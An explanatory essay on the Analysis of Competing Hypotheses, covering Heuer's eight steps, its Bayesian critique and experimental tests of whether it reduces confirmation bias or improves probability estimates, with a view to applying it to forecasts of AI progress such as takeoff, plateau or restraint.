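# Using the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to forecast AI futures

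## How the method works and why it might suit AI forecasting

The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a procedure for choosing among several explanations of the same facts, or several predictions about what will follow from them. The analyst draws up a matrix with the rival hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, marks in each cell how well the evidence fits the hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. ACH comes from intelligence work, where information is usually incomplete and sometimes deliberately false, and people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) face a related difficulty.

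People who expect AI progress to take off and people who expect it to level off can each list facts that fit their view, but many of those facts fit the other view too. If AI companies spend more on data centres every year, for example, the first group can say that firms are preparing for a takeoff, while the second can say that firms have to spend more because each further gain costs more than the last. A record score on a standard test also fits both views, since scores could keep breaking records until progress levelled off. Both lists can be accurate and grow for years without bringing the two sides closer to agreement.

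Four futures can represent the range of opinion. In a takeoff, AI systems do much of the research on AI, and progress becomes at least twice as fast, a speedup beyond what growth in computing power explains. Under compute-bound progress, the speed of AI progress rises and falls with the supply of computing power. In a plateau, progress falls below half its recent speed even though computing power keeps growing and nobody is holding progress back. Under restraint, progress also falls below half its recent speed, but because laws, agreements or developers' own decisions limit the training of new systems. These descriptions need to be more precise before they can serve as the columns of a matrix, but they are enough to follow the method.

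### The habit the method attacks

The standard account of ACH is in Richards J. Heuer Jr.'s *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) published and which consists largely of articles Heuer wrote for the agency's internal use between 1978 and 1986. Heuer selected the psychological research on how people judge incomplete and ambiguous information that seemed most useful to analysts. The eighth chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out the method in eight steps. ACH is now one of many structured analytic techniques, written step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning visible and less biased.

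Heuer wanted to stop analysts from satisficing, which means taking the first answer that seems good enough. An analyst who does this starts with the answer that feels most likely and checks whether the available information supports it. If it does, the search ends there. If it does not, the analyst either dismisses the information as misleading or tries another answer in the same way. A favoured answer nearly always has plenty of support, and the analyst never notices that most of this support is just as consistent with answers nobody has examined. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or give more weight to evidence for what one already believes, makes this worse. Weighing all the answers together would help, but Heuer thought that most people cannot hold even three to five hypotheses in mind while fitting each new fact to each of them, so the method sets out the hypotheses and evidence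 in a table.

Expertise alone does not prevent these mistakes. In the book's foreword, Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA Deputy Director of Intelligence, recalled forecasts that turned out completely wrong despite plausible premises, sound logic and almost unanimous agreement. He wrote that experts make these mistakes as often as other people do, and that their confidence can make the damage worse.

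### The eight steps

Heuer illustrates the method with the question of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He invented the evidence and the marks, so the matrix doesn't show what US agencies knew or thought at the time.

Step 1 is to list the hypotheses. Heuer wanted a group of people with different backgrounds to do this, because research had found individuals rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and analysts can't choose the right answer if it isn't on the list. The group collects every idea, however remote, before deciding which to examine in detail. There is no correct number of hypotheses, but Heuer advised listing more when the uncertainty is greater or the conclusion matters more, and thought that more than seven might be unmanageable. The Iraq example has three: Iraq will not retaliate, it will sponsor some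 minor terrorist actions, or it is planning a major terrorist attack.

Step 2 is to list the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Heuer counted assumptions as evidence, including assumptions about what another government wants, because they often drive the final judgment. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what they should and should not expect to see if it were true. The list also includes expected signs that are missing. When an analyst is judging whether a country will attack, the preparations its army has not made may matter more than the ones it has.

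India's nuclear tests of 1998 show what can happen when analysts skip that question. Admiral Jeremiah said at a news conference that June that US intelligence had reported "there was no indication the Indians would test in the near term". Heuer objected that such a report confuses an unproven hypothesis, which nobody has evidence for, with a disproved one, which there is positive evidence against. Had the analysts used ACH, he argued, one hypothesis would certainly have been that India was about to test and was hiding its preparations to avoid international pressure. Analysts should expect to see very little if that hypothesis is true, so seeing very little was hardly a reason to reject it. They would have had to ask instead what motive and means India had for concealment, and how well US intelligence could detect what it was hiding.

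This is all hindsight, so it does not show that analysts with a matrix would have foreseen the tests. But the rule still holds without this case. Before analysts write that there is no evidence of something, they should ask whether the evidence would be visible if it existed. For example, if AI systems were speeding up research inside an AI company, outsiders might hear of it late, so the lack of public signs would be weak evidence against a takeoff.

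In step 3, the analyst fills in the matrix. Heuer thought this was the step people are most likely to overlook or misunderstand. The analyst works across the rows, judging how consistent one item of evidence is with every hypothesis before moving to the next item. The analyst can record each judgment as a plus or minus, a letter or a short note, and can also note how important each item is and how easily someone could have faked it.

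Working across a row shows whether the item is diagnostic, meaning more probable under some hypotheses than under others. Heuer gives the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor decide which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause one. Similarly, in the Iraq matrix, Saddam Hussein's public statement about retaliation is consistent with all three hypotheses, because he might promise restraint and then strike, or threaten and then do nothing. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, since they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate than if it is not. Heuer gives one assumption a double minus in the column for no retaliation, which marks it as a very strong argument against that hypothesis.

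In Step 4 the analyst rewords hypotheses, adds any that have emerged during the work, merges any two that no evidence can tell apart, and adds any factor that has influenced the judgment but isn't in the matrix. The analyst also moves items without diagnostic value to a separate list. Saddam's statement would be moved, and so would a row with a minus under every hypothesis, though its lack of diagnostic value is easier to miss. *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) includes such a row in a matrix about an invented threat to oil facilities in Iran. The row, an assumption that terrorists prefer a target near a road, has a minus under all five hypotheses. It looks like a lot of contrary evidence, but deleting it removes one minus from every column and leaves the ranking unchanged.

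In Step 5 the analyst works down the columns, trying to reject one hypothesis at a time. Heuer prefers rejecting hypotheses to defending them because a single inconsistent item of evidence may be enough to rule one out, whereas no amount of consistent evidence can prove one true, since the same evidence may also be consistent with another. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is therefore probably the most likely, and the pluses matter far less.

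Analysts often do this with numbers. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a version in which marks run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and the analyst adds up only the negative ones. In the paper's example, hypothesis A has four marks of 2 and one of −2, while hypothesis B has three zeros, a 1 and a −1. B ranks first, with a total of −1 against −2, although four of the five items are highly consistent with A and only one is at all consistent with B. Mandel and his co-authors see this as a defect. Heuer called the ranking by minuses only a rough one, because some evidence matters more than other evidence and a single mark cannot capture degrees of inconsistency.

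He also insisted that the analyst, not the matrix, makes the decision. He wrote that an analyst who disagrees with the ranking must have left out an important factor and should add it. But an analyst who is attached to an answer can keep adding rows until the matrix supports it. The written record offers some protection, since a colleague can see which rows are there and dispute them.

In Step 6, the analyst tests how much the conclusion depends on a few items by going back to the most diagnostic ones and asking what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or open to another reading. In the Iraq case, the first to check is the assumption with the double minus, because it is the main reason the conclusion favours some form of retaliation. The broadcasts also deserve a second look, because Iraq could have staged them if it knew that the Americans were listening.

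In step 7, the analyst writes a report, which should give the relative likelihood of every hypothesis and explain why the rejected ones were rejected. Heuer pointed out that "probably true" can mean anything from a 55 to an 85 percent chance, so the chance of being wrong could be anywhere from 15 to 45 percent. Someone who has to act on the report may need a fallback plan in case the conclusion is wrong.

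Step 8 is to name milestones, which are observations that would significantly change the probabilities. Readers can then check events against the list. Analysts will also find it harder to explain away an awkward development once they have written down that it would matter.

In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer claimed that the procedure raises the odds of a right answer and commonly leaves people less sure of what they thought they knew. He did not promise correct answers, and wrote that the result still depends on fallible intuition applied to incomplete and ambiguous information. He called the procedure a "proven process", but the chapter's notes cite no test of it.

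### Likelihood, prior probability and Bayes' rule

Heuer also allowed analysts to replace the pluses and minuses with a more exact measure, the probability of seeing an item of evidence if the hypothesis is true. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood. An item is diagnostic when its likelihood differs from one hypothesis to another.

A likelihood is not yet the probability that the hypothesis is true. For that one also needs a prior probability, the probability given to the hypothesis before counting the evidence. Bayes' rule joins the two. Multiply the prior of each hypothesis by its likelihood, then divide each product by the sum of all the products:

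P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ the sum of P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) over all the hypotheses

Here H is the hypothesis and E the evidence, and the upright bar means "given".

A medical example with invented figures shows how the rule works. A patient has either illness A or illness B. Among similar patients, 10 percent have A and 90 percent have B, so these are the priors. Each illness causes a fever in 90 percent of cases, and the patient has a fever. Multiplying each prior by the probability of a fever gives 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for A and 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 for B. Dividing 0.09 by the sum of the two products, 0.90, gives 0.10, so the fever does not change the probability of A.

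Then a blood test comes back positive, as it does in 95 percent of patients with A and 5 percent of those with B. The products are now 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 for A and 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 for B. Because the test is diagnostic, it raises A's share to 0.095 ÷ 0.140, or about 68 percent, which no number of fevers could do.

The prior matters as much as the test. If only 1 patient in 100 had A to begin with, the same positive result would raise the probability of A to about 16 percent, and B would still be about five times likelier. An ACH matrix would look identical in both cases, with a plus under A and a minus under B, and A would rank first in both. A committee objected in the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) that ACH gives no weight to how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand. Valtorta and colleagues proposed fixing this by turning the matrix into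 a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which every hypothesis must have a prior. Their version also records how strong an item of evidence is, whereas a plus sign could stand for strong evidence or for almost none. In one invented case, they gave an item a likelihood of 0.7 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false, which multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by 70.

In the case of India's tests, the probability of seeing no indications was high whether India was hiding its preparations or had no plans to test. Because the two likelihoods were so close, the lack of indications should barely change the prior, whatever it was. An unproven hypothesis can have a low probability simply because it started with one, whereas a disproved hypothesis has become improbable because of the evidence.

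Intelligence analysts have occasionally used Bayes' rule. The National Research Council committee mentions its application to the Cuban missile crisis and to continual assessment of the chance of war in the Middle East. An article in the CIA's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes its use in identifying military units in photographs from the weapons, buildings and local improvements that appear together. Resistance has mostly been to the use of numbers. The National Intelligence Council, which publishes the joint estimates of the US agencies, wrote in 2007 that precise figures would imply more rigour than it intended. The committee disagreed, arguing that words such as "likely" or "rarely" mean different things to different people, and that analysts who fear false precision can state a range or show how the result changes with the assumptions.

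### From optional aid to official requirement

According to Mandel and colleagues, ACH and similar techniques were largely optional for years. That changed after reviewers partly blamed intelligence failures for the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Mandel and colleagues write that the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 made structured analytic techniques mandatory in US intelligence production, and that Britain and other Western countries adopted much the same reforms. Training followed, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) served as a reference for the agency's foundation courses in analysis.

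The official handbooks recommended ACH warmly. Mandel and colleagues quote the US government's 2009 primer, which includes ACH among only nine techniques, as calling it "a highly effective technique" for analysts with a lot of information to take in, but they add that the primer cites no evidence for this. The British handbook describes ACH as a way to consider all the evidence against all the hypotheses "as objectively as possible". Researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, found that the US agencies strongly emphasised structured techniques but made little effort to learn whether they improved the analysis. Official adoption is therefore poor evidence that ACH works, and experiments by others have had mixed results.

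### The case for trying it on AI

The argument for using ACH on AI futures has to rest on how well the method fits the problem, and in some respects it fits well. Much of the evidence about AI is consistent with several hypotheses, as a fever is with many illnesses. Checking an item against every hypothesis in its row is a quick way to find this out before the item has persuaded anybody. Some of the best-placed witnesses are companies with reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors or conceal it from competitors, so Heuer's note on how easily someone could fake an item is useful here. Two forecasters who disagree about a takeoff can also compare their matrices cell by cell. They may find that they differ over a single row, or that they agree on every row and differ only in their priors.

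The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses suits AI forecasting less well in two respects. Whether AI progress will stall or speed up may depend on discoveries and political decisions that nobody has made yet, so today's evidence bears on it only through the causes already at work. Analysts asking in the spring of 1998 if India was preparing a nuclear test were looking for a fact that already existed, however well hidden. Priors are also harder to set for AI. A doctor can count earlier patients, but there are no earlier AI takeoffs to count, so any prior for one is a judgment that another reasonable person may reject.

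Interest in combining forecasting with intelligence analysis is recent and still general. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that forecasting, with its explicit probabilities and carefully designed questions, can strengthen established techniques such as scenario planning without replacing them. A preliminary search found no published ACH matrix on AI futures. By Heuer's rule, the existence of one is unproven rather than disproved, especially since an intelligence agency that had made one would have little reason to publish it.

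## Experiments on whether the method reduces confirmation bias

Confirmation bias can take several forms, and ACH might correct one without affecting the others. Suppose a forecaster expects an AI takeoff. They may be biased in the evidence they seek, looking mainly for stories of AI systems doing research and never asking how many such projects failed. They may be biased in how they interpret evidence, taking a neutral or even unfavourable report as a sign of takeoff. Or they may interpret every report correctly but be biased in how they weigh them, counting the favourable ones heavily and dismissing the rest. This last bias is especially hard to correct, because the forecaster can honestly say they have looked at both sides.

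In theory, ACH's wider search, row-by-row marking and ranking by minuses should help with all of these. But people can still fill in the matrix according to their own opinions, and only a handful of experiments have checked whether they do.

### Army analysts and an early test

Professional analysts show confirmation bias too. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment that Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner published in 1989. Pairs of Army intelligence analysts studied a battlefield where the enemy could attack along any of three routes. Each pair named the most likely route and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The pairs then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

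The evidence stayed balanced between the two main routes, so a pair that favoured one of them had no good reason to become more confident. Yet confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route a pair had started with. At the end, the analysts rated all 45 reports from −2 to +2 by how far each contradicted or supported the route they thought most likely. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary, but they gave them less weight than favourable ones, often called them neutral, and sometimes decided that the enemy had planted them. Armies do plant false reports, so the suspicion was not foolish, but the analysts directed it at reports that contradicted the route they favoured.

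Robert Folker, a US Air Force master sergeant, tested a remedy, ACH, which Tolcott and his co-authors had not done. Cheikes and colleagues knew of no other experiment on its effectiveness before their own. Folker gave intelligence analysts two problems, each with fewer than 20 items of evidence, and ACH helped them solve one problem but not the other. The Joint Military Intelligence College published his paper in January 2000. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, publicised it and reported that Folker saw "significant advantages" in ACH over less formal approaches. One success in two problems is weak evidence for that view. Folker also counted right answers rather than measuring bias, and an analyst can weigh the evidence unfairly and still happen to be right.

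### The battleship experiment

Cheikes and his three co-authors ran the first direct test of whether ACH weakens confirmation bias. They did it for MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that does research for government agencies. They also tested whether Tolcott's result would hold up in another complicated task. Lehner was an author of both Tolcott's study and this one, which had 24 participants. A 2008 journal article by Lehner and colleagues reports the same MITRE experiment.

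The participants were volunteers from a large research and development company, 20 men and 4 women, with a median age of 47.5. Half had worked as intelligence analysts, for between 1 and 18 years. The researchers randomly assigned 12 people to use ACH and 12 to work without it. Everyone took part by email in a single sitting of two hours or less.

Participants had to judge what caused an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. Nobody has settled the question. The researchers used three hypotheses that the US Navy had considered: a crewman rammed the bags of powder into the gun too fast or too far, friction created static electricity that caused a spark, or the gun captain hid an incendiary device between the bags. Participants received 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15. Most items were a paragraph long, and they included statements from experts who contradicted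 each other. After each round, participants divided 100 points among the three hypotheses according to how likely they thought each one was.

The ACH group began with a tutorial that stressed evidence against hypotheses and included a practice matrix. As they read each item of evidence, they rated it from −2 to +2 for each of the three hypotheses. The other group just read the evidence and allotted the points. They filled in a matrix only after all four rounds.

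The researchers had arranged the evidence to create an early favourite and then undermine it. The first two rounds contained nothing against any hypothesis and favoured the ramming and the gun captain over friction. The last two rounds brought evidence against all three, but least against friction. The researchers' marks gave friction a negative total of −2 and each of the other two −4.75, so friction should have come first under Heuer's rule.

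Friction did not come first in either group. On average, the ACH group finished with 36.4 points on ramming and 31.6 on friction, and the other group with 42.8 and 28.5. Between the first and last rounds, friction gained almost nine points in the ACH group and lost nearly two in the other. But one participant took 42 points away from friction and another added 40, and with individual differences that large, chance could easily account for the difference between the groups. Cheikes and colleagues also cautioned that participants did not always agree with how the researchers had marked the evidence, and that someone who read it differently had no reason to switch to friction.

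The researchers measured confirmation bias in a way that did not depend on which hypothesis was best. They correlated the points each participant gave a hypothesis after one round with the marks the same participant gave it in the next round. The correlation should be close to 0 if people judge new evidence without regard to what they already believe, and 1 if their marks follow their beliefs perfectly. Three hypotheses and three pairs of successive rounds gave nine correlations, which the researchers combined into one figure for each group.

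The figure was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it. Both were clearly above zero, but the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. People who had just read a tutorial on disconfirming evidence and who marked every item against every hypothesis still tended to give higher marks to hypotheses they already believed.

A correlation of this kind may partly reflect what people knew before the experiment, not just bias. Somebody who knows a lot about static electricity might reasonably give friction more points after the first round and also find the later evidence for friction more convincing. Random assignment should spread such people roughly evenly across both groups, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than either group's figure alone. With only 12 people in each group, however, chance could still make the split quite uneven.

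### Reading evidence and weighing it

Cheikes and colleagues then asked whether the participants were misreading evidence or only weighing it unfairly. Participants misread an item outright, marking it as evidence for a hypothesis when the researchers had marked it as evidence against or vice versa, only 14 times out of 984 opportunities.

More often, participants gave a plus or a minus to an item that the researchers considered irrelevant to the hypothesis. This happened in 247 of 3,336 cases. ACH did not reduce these errors, but it split them more evenly between pluses and minuses. In the last three rounds, the group without ACH made 78 of them, of which 61 were pluses, while the ACH group made 101, of which 53 were pluses. The difference in the split was statistically significant, and Cheikes and colleagues counted it as an improvement. But the extra pluses in the group without ACH did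 not go especially to the hypotheses that people already favoured. These participants tended to see support for every hypothesis, which is not confirmation bias.

The minuses are less encouraging. The ACH group gave 48 minuses to items that the researchers thought irrelevant, while the other group gave 17. The tutorial had told the ACH group to look for evidence against hypotheses, which may have made them more inclined to find it. Under a rule that ignores pluses and adds up minuses, an undeserved minus does more damage than an undeserved plus. In a matrix about AI, an analyst determined to find something against every future could rule one out because of rows that hardly concern it.

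Most of the bias was in how participants weighted the evidence. After the researchers removed the 14 reversed marks, the correlation between belief and later marks for relevant evidence was 0.30 with ACH and 0.46 without it. For example, a participant might mark a solid piece of evidence +2 under a favourite hypothesis and equally solid evidence +1 or 0 under another. Tolcott's army analysts had weighted evidence in much the same way.

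### The result for people without experience

The most favourable result for ACH comes from splitting the 24 participants by whether they had worked as intelligence analysts. The figures are the combined correlations between a participant's belief in a hypothesis and the marks they gave it in the next round.

| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.28 | 0.36 | Not significant |
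| 12 without analysis experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) | Significant |
| 12 with analysis experience | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) | Not significant |

The drop from 0.77 to 0.19 is weak evidence that ACH helps newcomers, partly because the sample was so small. The 0.77 figure comes from five participants who didn't use ACH, and one or two unusually stubborn people among them could have raised it a lot. If the effect is real, it is very large, and ACH would be worth teaching to newcomers whatever it does for professionals.

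The researchers also had not planned the comparison. They called the presence of 12 analysts in the sample "fortuitous", since they had not selected anyone for experience. Researchers who look at enough subgroups after an experiment will usually find one in which the treatment seems to work. The normal next step is a new experiment on that subgroup, but nobody seems to have run one.

The significance test also overstated the amount of information in the data. Each person supplied nine pairs of figures, one for every hypothesis in every pair of rounds, and the test treated all nine as separate observations, so seven people became 63 observations and five became 45. Nine judgments from one person provide less information than one judgment from each of nine people, because personal habits carry over from round to round. The points also had to add up to 100, so anyone who raised one hypothesis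 had to lower another.

With 63 and 45 observations, the test statistic for the difference between 0.77 and 0.19 was 4.15 in absolute value, where about 1.96 is enough for significance. If each person counts as one observation, the numbers fall to 7 and 5, and the same formula gives about 0.96. This overcorrects, because nine judgments provide more information about a person than one. A fair figure probably lies somewhere in between, and the published data aren't enough to tell whether it would exceed 1.96.

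Timing is another possible explanation. The ACH group marked each item as they read it, whereas the other group marked all 60 at the end, when they had already reached a conclusion and might have adjusted their marks to suit it. Cheikes and colleagues found no sign that the delay mattered, but they could check this only among the experienced analysts. Among the other participants, a real benefit of ACH would have been mixed up with any effect of timing. Timing could therefore still explain the result in that group, which was the only one in which ACH appeared to work.

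Cheikes and colleagues concluded that ACH in its existing form was not a robust way to reduce confirmation bias, but they thought the results were good enough to justify trying variations.

### A British test

Martha Whitesmith, then a doctoral student at King's College London, tested the version of ACH that the UK Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff. Her experiment, published in 2019, used a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, most of it drawn from the official US review of 2005. Participants had to choose between two hypotheses, each starting at 50 percent. According to a reader's notes on Hypothesis (2024), a web annotation service, the sample consisted of seven people from British intelligence and 39 staff and students of King's College.

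Besides confirmation bias, Whitesmith tested for serial position effects, in which the order of information sways people's judgment. ACH made no statistically significant difference to the share of participants who showed either, or to how much confirmation bias affected their analysis. She calculated that an experiment of this size had a 78 percent chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), but only a 45 percent chance of detecting a medium one (0.5). The result therefore counts against a large benefit, but the experiment could well have missed a medium one.

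Whitesmith found that the possibility that somebody was lying most influenced how credible participants thought a piece of information was. Participants rated credibility, but the Cabinet Office version of the method left those ratings out of its totals, which scored only how well each item distinguished between the hypotheses. The official training therefore did not include Heuer's concern about faked evidence in the result, although the participants evidently shared it.

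Whitesmith also disputed the MITRE team's reading of their experiment. She thought their weighting effect looked more like primacy, the tendency for early information to count for more than later information, than confirmation bias. The design makes the two hard to separate, because people formed their favourites in the early rounds. Under either reading, ACH did not reliably remove the effect. Since primacy may play a part, an easy precaution is to have a second person mark the rows of the matrix in a different order.

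### The layout of the table and the rule for counting

Other researchers have tested parts of ACH instead of the whole. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024), Dhami, Belton and colleagues tested whether the layout of the matrix matters. They recruited 161 staff and students at a British university, with an average age of 20, and gave them problems with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence. The researchers had already marked each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. They randomly assigned 55 people to see the usual ACH table with hypotheses as columns, 51 to see a table with hypotheses as rows, and 55 to read a paragraph of text about each hypothesis.

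In one problem, people who relied only on consistent evidence would choose hypothesis A, while those who considered inconsistent evidence, alone or with the rest, would choose B. Overall, 56.5 percent chose A. The layout made a statistically significant difference. Most people who saw the hypotheses as rows chose B, but most of those who saw the standard ACH table or the text chose A. The standard matrix thus had no visible effect on the tendency to count only supporting evidence, whereas putting the hypotheses in rows seemed to reduce it.

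Dhami and her co-authors suggest that people find it easier to read along a row than down a column, and that giving each hypothesis its own row lets them consider one at a time. This is plausible, but the finding comes from one choice in one problem by people with no training in ACH. The researchers filled in the cells themselves, so they did not test whether working across a row helps analysts mark the evidence. A team could get the benefits of both layouts by marking the evidence in the standard table, then swapping its rows and columns before comparing the hypotheses.

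The layout did not affect whether people noticed a change in credibility. The researchers changed the credibility of the evidence between two versions of a problem, so that someone who paid attention should switch from A to B. Among those who chose A in the first version, 77 percent switched with the ACH table, 78 percent with hypotheses as rows and 75 percent with text.

In their second study, Dhami and colleagues gave similar problems to 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets on the first day of a training course. All of them saw the standard ACH layout, and there was no comparison group. About two-thirds (66.1 percent) balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis. Another 19.4 percent relied only on consistent evidence, as most of the British students had done with the same problem in the same layout, and 14.5 percent relied only on inconsistent evidence. Because the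 two samples differed in age, sex and occupation, it is impossible to tell whether experience caused the difference.

Nine people (14.5 percent) followed ACH's rule of using only inconsistent evidence. Only a third of them reacted to the change in credibility, compared with 98 percent of those who balanced consistent and inconsistent evidence. Part of this gap may come from the rule itself, since someone who leaves out supporting evidence has no reason to react when it loses credibility. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but an analyst who ignores supporting evidence clearly can miss something important.

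These studies used the term "confirmation bias" loosely. Their problems gave participants no initial reason to prefer one hypothesis, so a participant who counted only the supporting evidence was using a poor rule rather than protecting a belief. An AI forecaster who has publicly argued for a plateau already has a belief to protect, and the army and battleship experiments are closer to that situation.

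### Looking for evidence

Unlike the experiments described so far, *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2020) tested ACH by letting people choose their evidence. In the 2020 experiment, 191 law students read about a criminal case with one main suspect and could ask 6 questions from a list of 24. Half of the listed questions were about incriminating information, and half were about information that might clear the suspect. One group had learned about ACH, while the other had received general information about biases.

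Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect and rated the exonerating evidence as more important to their decision, although Maegherman and colleagues had expected them to favor incriminating evidence. Neither group showed confirmation bias, so there was none for ACH to reduce. The students may have absorbed the presumption of innocence from their studies, or the warning about biases may have been enough to make the comparison group careful. The researchers also concluded that the students had not applied ACH properly. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that ACH improves the search for evidence, but it was a poor test of that claim.

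### What defenders can fairly reply

Taken at face value, the experiments suggest that ACH changed how people read evidence and how they weighed it, each in one small group. The MITRE volunteers who used it no longer favoured pluses when they misread irrelevant items, and the seven without analysis experience were less influenced by their beliefs when weighing evidence than five comparable people were. Nobody has shown that ACH reduces confirmation bias in experienced analysts, or that it changes which evidence people look for. Supporters can still argue that the tests were too weak to detect a benefit.

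With only 12 people in each group, the MITRE experiment was unlikely to detect a benefit unless it was large. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, made the same criticism of nearly all the earlier work. They also pointed out that some people in the comparison groups already knew ACH and may have used it, which would hide part of any benefit. The annotator on Hypothesis suggested that Heuer's work may already have reduced confirmation bias among intelligence analysts in general. If so, present-day experiments would underestimate the effect of his ideas, but a new course in ACH would also have less bias left to reduce.

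Another fair complaint is that participants had too little training. The MITRE volunteers had only a tutorial and some practice within a two-hour sitting to learn an eight-step procedure. In the law-student experiment, according to Dhami and colleagues, only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix at all, and the average rating for its helpfulness was 57 out of 100. More training might produce better results, but in an experiment with fifty British analysts, only five of the 25 who had received half a day's training ranked the hypotheses by inconsistent evidence alone. Dhami and colleagues (2019) also cite a study by Trent, Voshell and Patterson in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. A defender can say that such people never really tested the method, but an organisation deciding whether to adopt it has to allow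 for staff who will behave the same way.

Most of the experiments also skipped ACH's opening steps, which Heuer hoped would provide much of the method's benefit. Participants were given the hypotheses, and usually the evidence too, so these experiments couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of possibilities they would otherwise miss. This could matter a good deal for AI, where a forecaster may never have considered restraint as an outcome separate from a plateau.

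Finally, people mostly worked alone, whereas supporters often recommend the matrix as a way for a group to organise disagreement. The main evidence on group use comes from a 2008 experiment by Convertino and colleagues, described in a 2019 paper by Dhami and colleagues. Nine teams of three students, working remotely, used a shared version of ACH on evidence that at first favoured one hypothesis and later balanced out. Confirmation bias persisted in all the teams, but it was stronger where the members had started with similar beliefs. Because every team used ACH, the experiment can't show whether the matrix helped. But it gives some reason, from a sample of 27 students, to have people who disagree about the answer fill in a matrix about AI futures.

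## Experiments on whether the method improves probability judgments

Reducing confirmation bias does not guarantee better probabilities. A forecaster can weigh every report on AI fairly and still assign a takeoff a probability of 40 percent when the evidence supports 10 percent, because they started from a poor prior or combined the reports badly. To measure accuracy directly, researchers need a problem whose correct probabilities they can calculate. Mandel and colleagues designed one for their experiment with fifty British analysts.

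### Four tribes and twelve clues

The analysts were attending a training course at a UK intelligence organisation. They had an average age of 28 and an average of 14 months' experience as analysts. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of them to take the course's ACH training first and then solve the problem using the eight steps. The other 25 solved it before their training, using any method they liked. The researchers still asked this second group to consider how likely each hypothesis was, name the most diagnostic information and explain why they rejected the alternatives, so the group received some of Heuer's advice without the procedure.

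In the problem, four tribes live in an invented region. The Acanda make up 5 percent of the population, the Bango 20 percent, the Conda 30 percent and the Dengo 45 percent. A government has captured a randomly chosen man and given him a truth serum, so his answers are reliable. The analysts know whether he has each of 12 features, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language, and what share of each tribe has it. They must estimate the probability that he belongs to each tribe.

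Bayes' rule gives the answer. If the man has a feature, its likelihood under a tribe is the share of the tribe that has it. If he lacks it, the likelihood is 1 minus that share. For example, he is under 40, as are 10 percent of the Acanda, so the likelihood is 0.10. He doesn't have a high socio-economic status, but 75 percent of the Acanda do, so the likelihood is 0.25. Multiplying all 12 likelihoods gives one very small number for each tribe.

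| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the 12 likelihoods, in millionths | 9.27 | 4.12 | 8.54 | 3.80 |
| Probability with equal priors | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |
| Share of the population | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Probability with those shares as priors | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

With equal priors, the Acanda are the most probable. But the clues favour them over the Conda by only about 1.09 to 1, and there are six times as many Conda. With the population shares (the base rates) as priors, the Acanda are the least probable. ACH has no step for making this correction.

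Adding up minuses wouldn't have identified the Conda either. If an analyst marks a cell −2 when the likelihood is 10 percent, −1 when it is 25 percent and 0 when it is higher, all four tribes score −7. Other schemes would give other totals, but any scheme this coarse discards much of the information in the percentages.

The calculation assumes that the clues are independent within each tribe. In a real population, people with jobs probably tend to have a higher socio-economic status, so the man's answers would give overlapping information and the correct figures would differ somewhat. Mandel and his co-authors acknowledged this, but found no sign that the analysts had considered whether the clues were related.

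### Accuracy with and without ACH

The researchers measured each analyst's mean absolute error, the average gap between the analyst's four probabilities and the calculated ones. The error averaged 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it. The p-value was 0.14, so a difference at least this large would arise about one time in seven if ACH had no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for ACH's effect ran from a 0.02 reduction in error to a 0.11 increase. This is good evidence that ACH does not greatly improve accuracy on this task, but only weak evidence that it reduces accuracy.

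Both groups did poorly. Random numbers between 0 and 1 would have had an average error of 0.33, so the analysts beat chance. But someone who gave every tribe 25 percent would have had an error of about 0.13, and someone who ignored the clues and copied the population shares would have had an error of 0.10.

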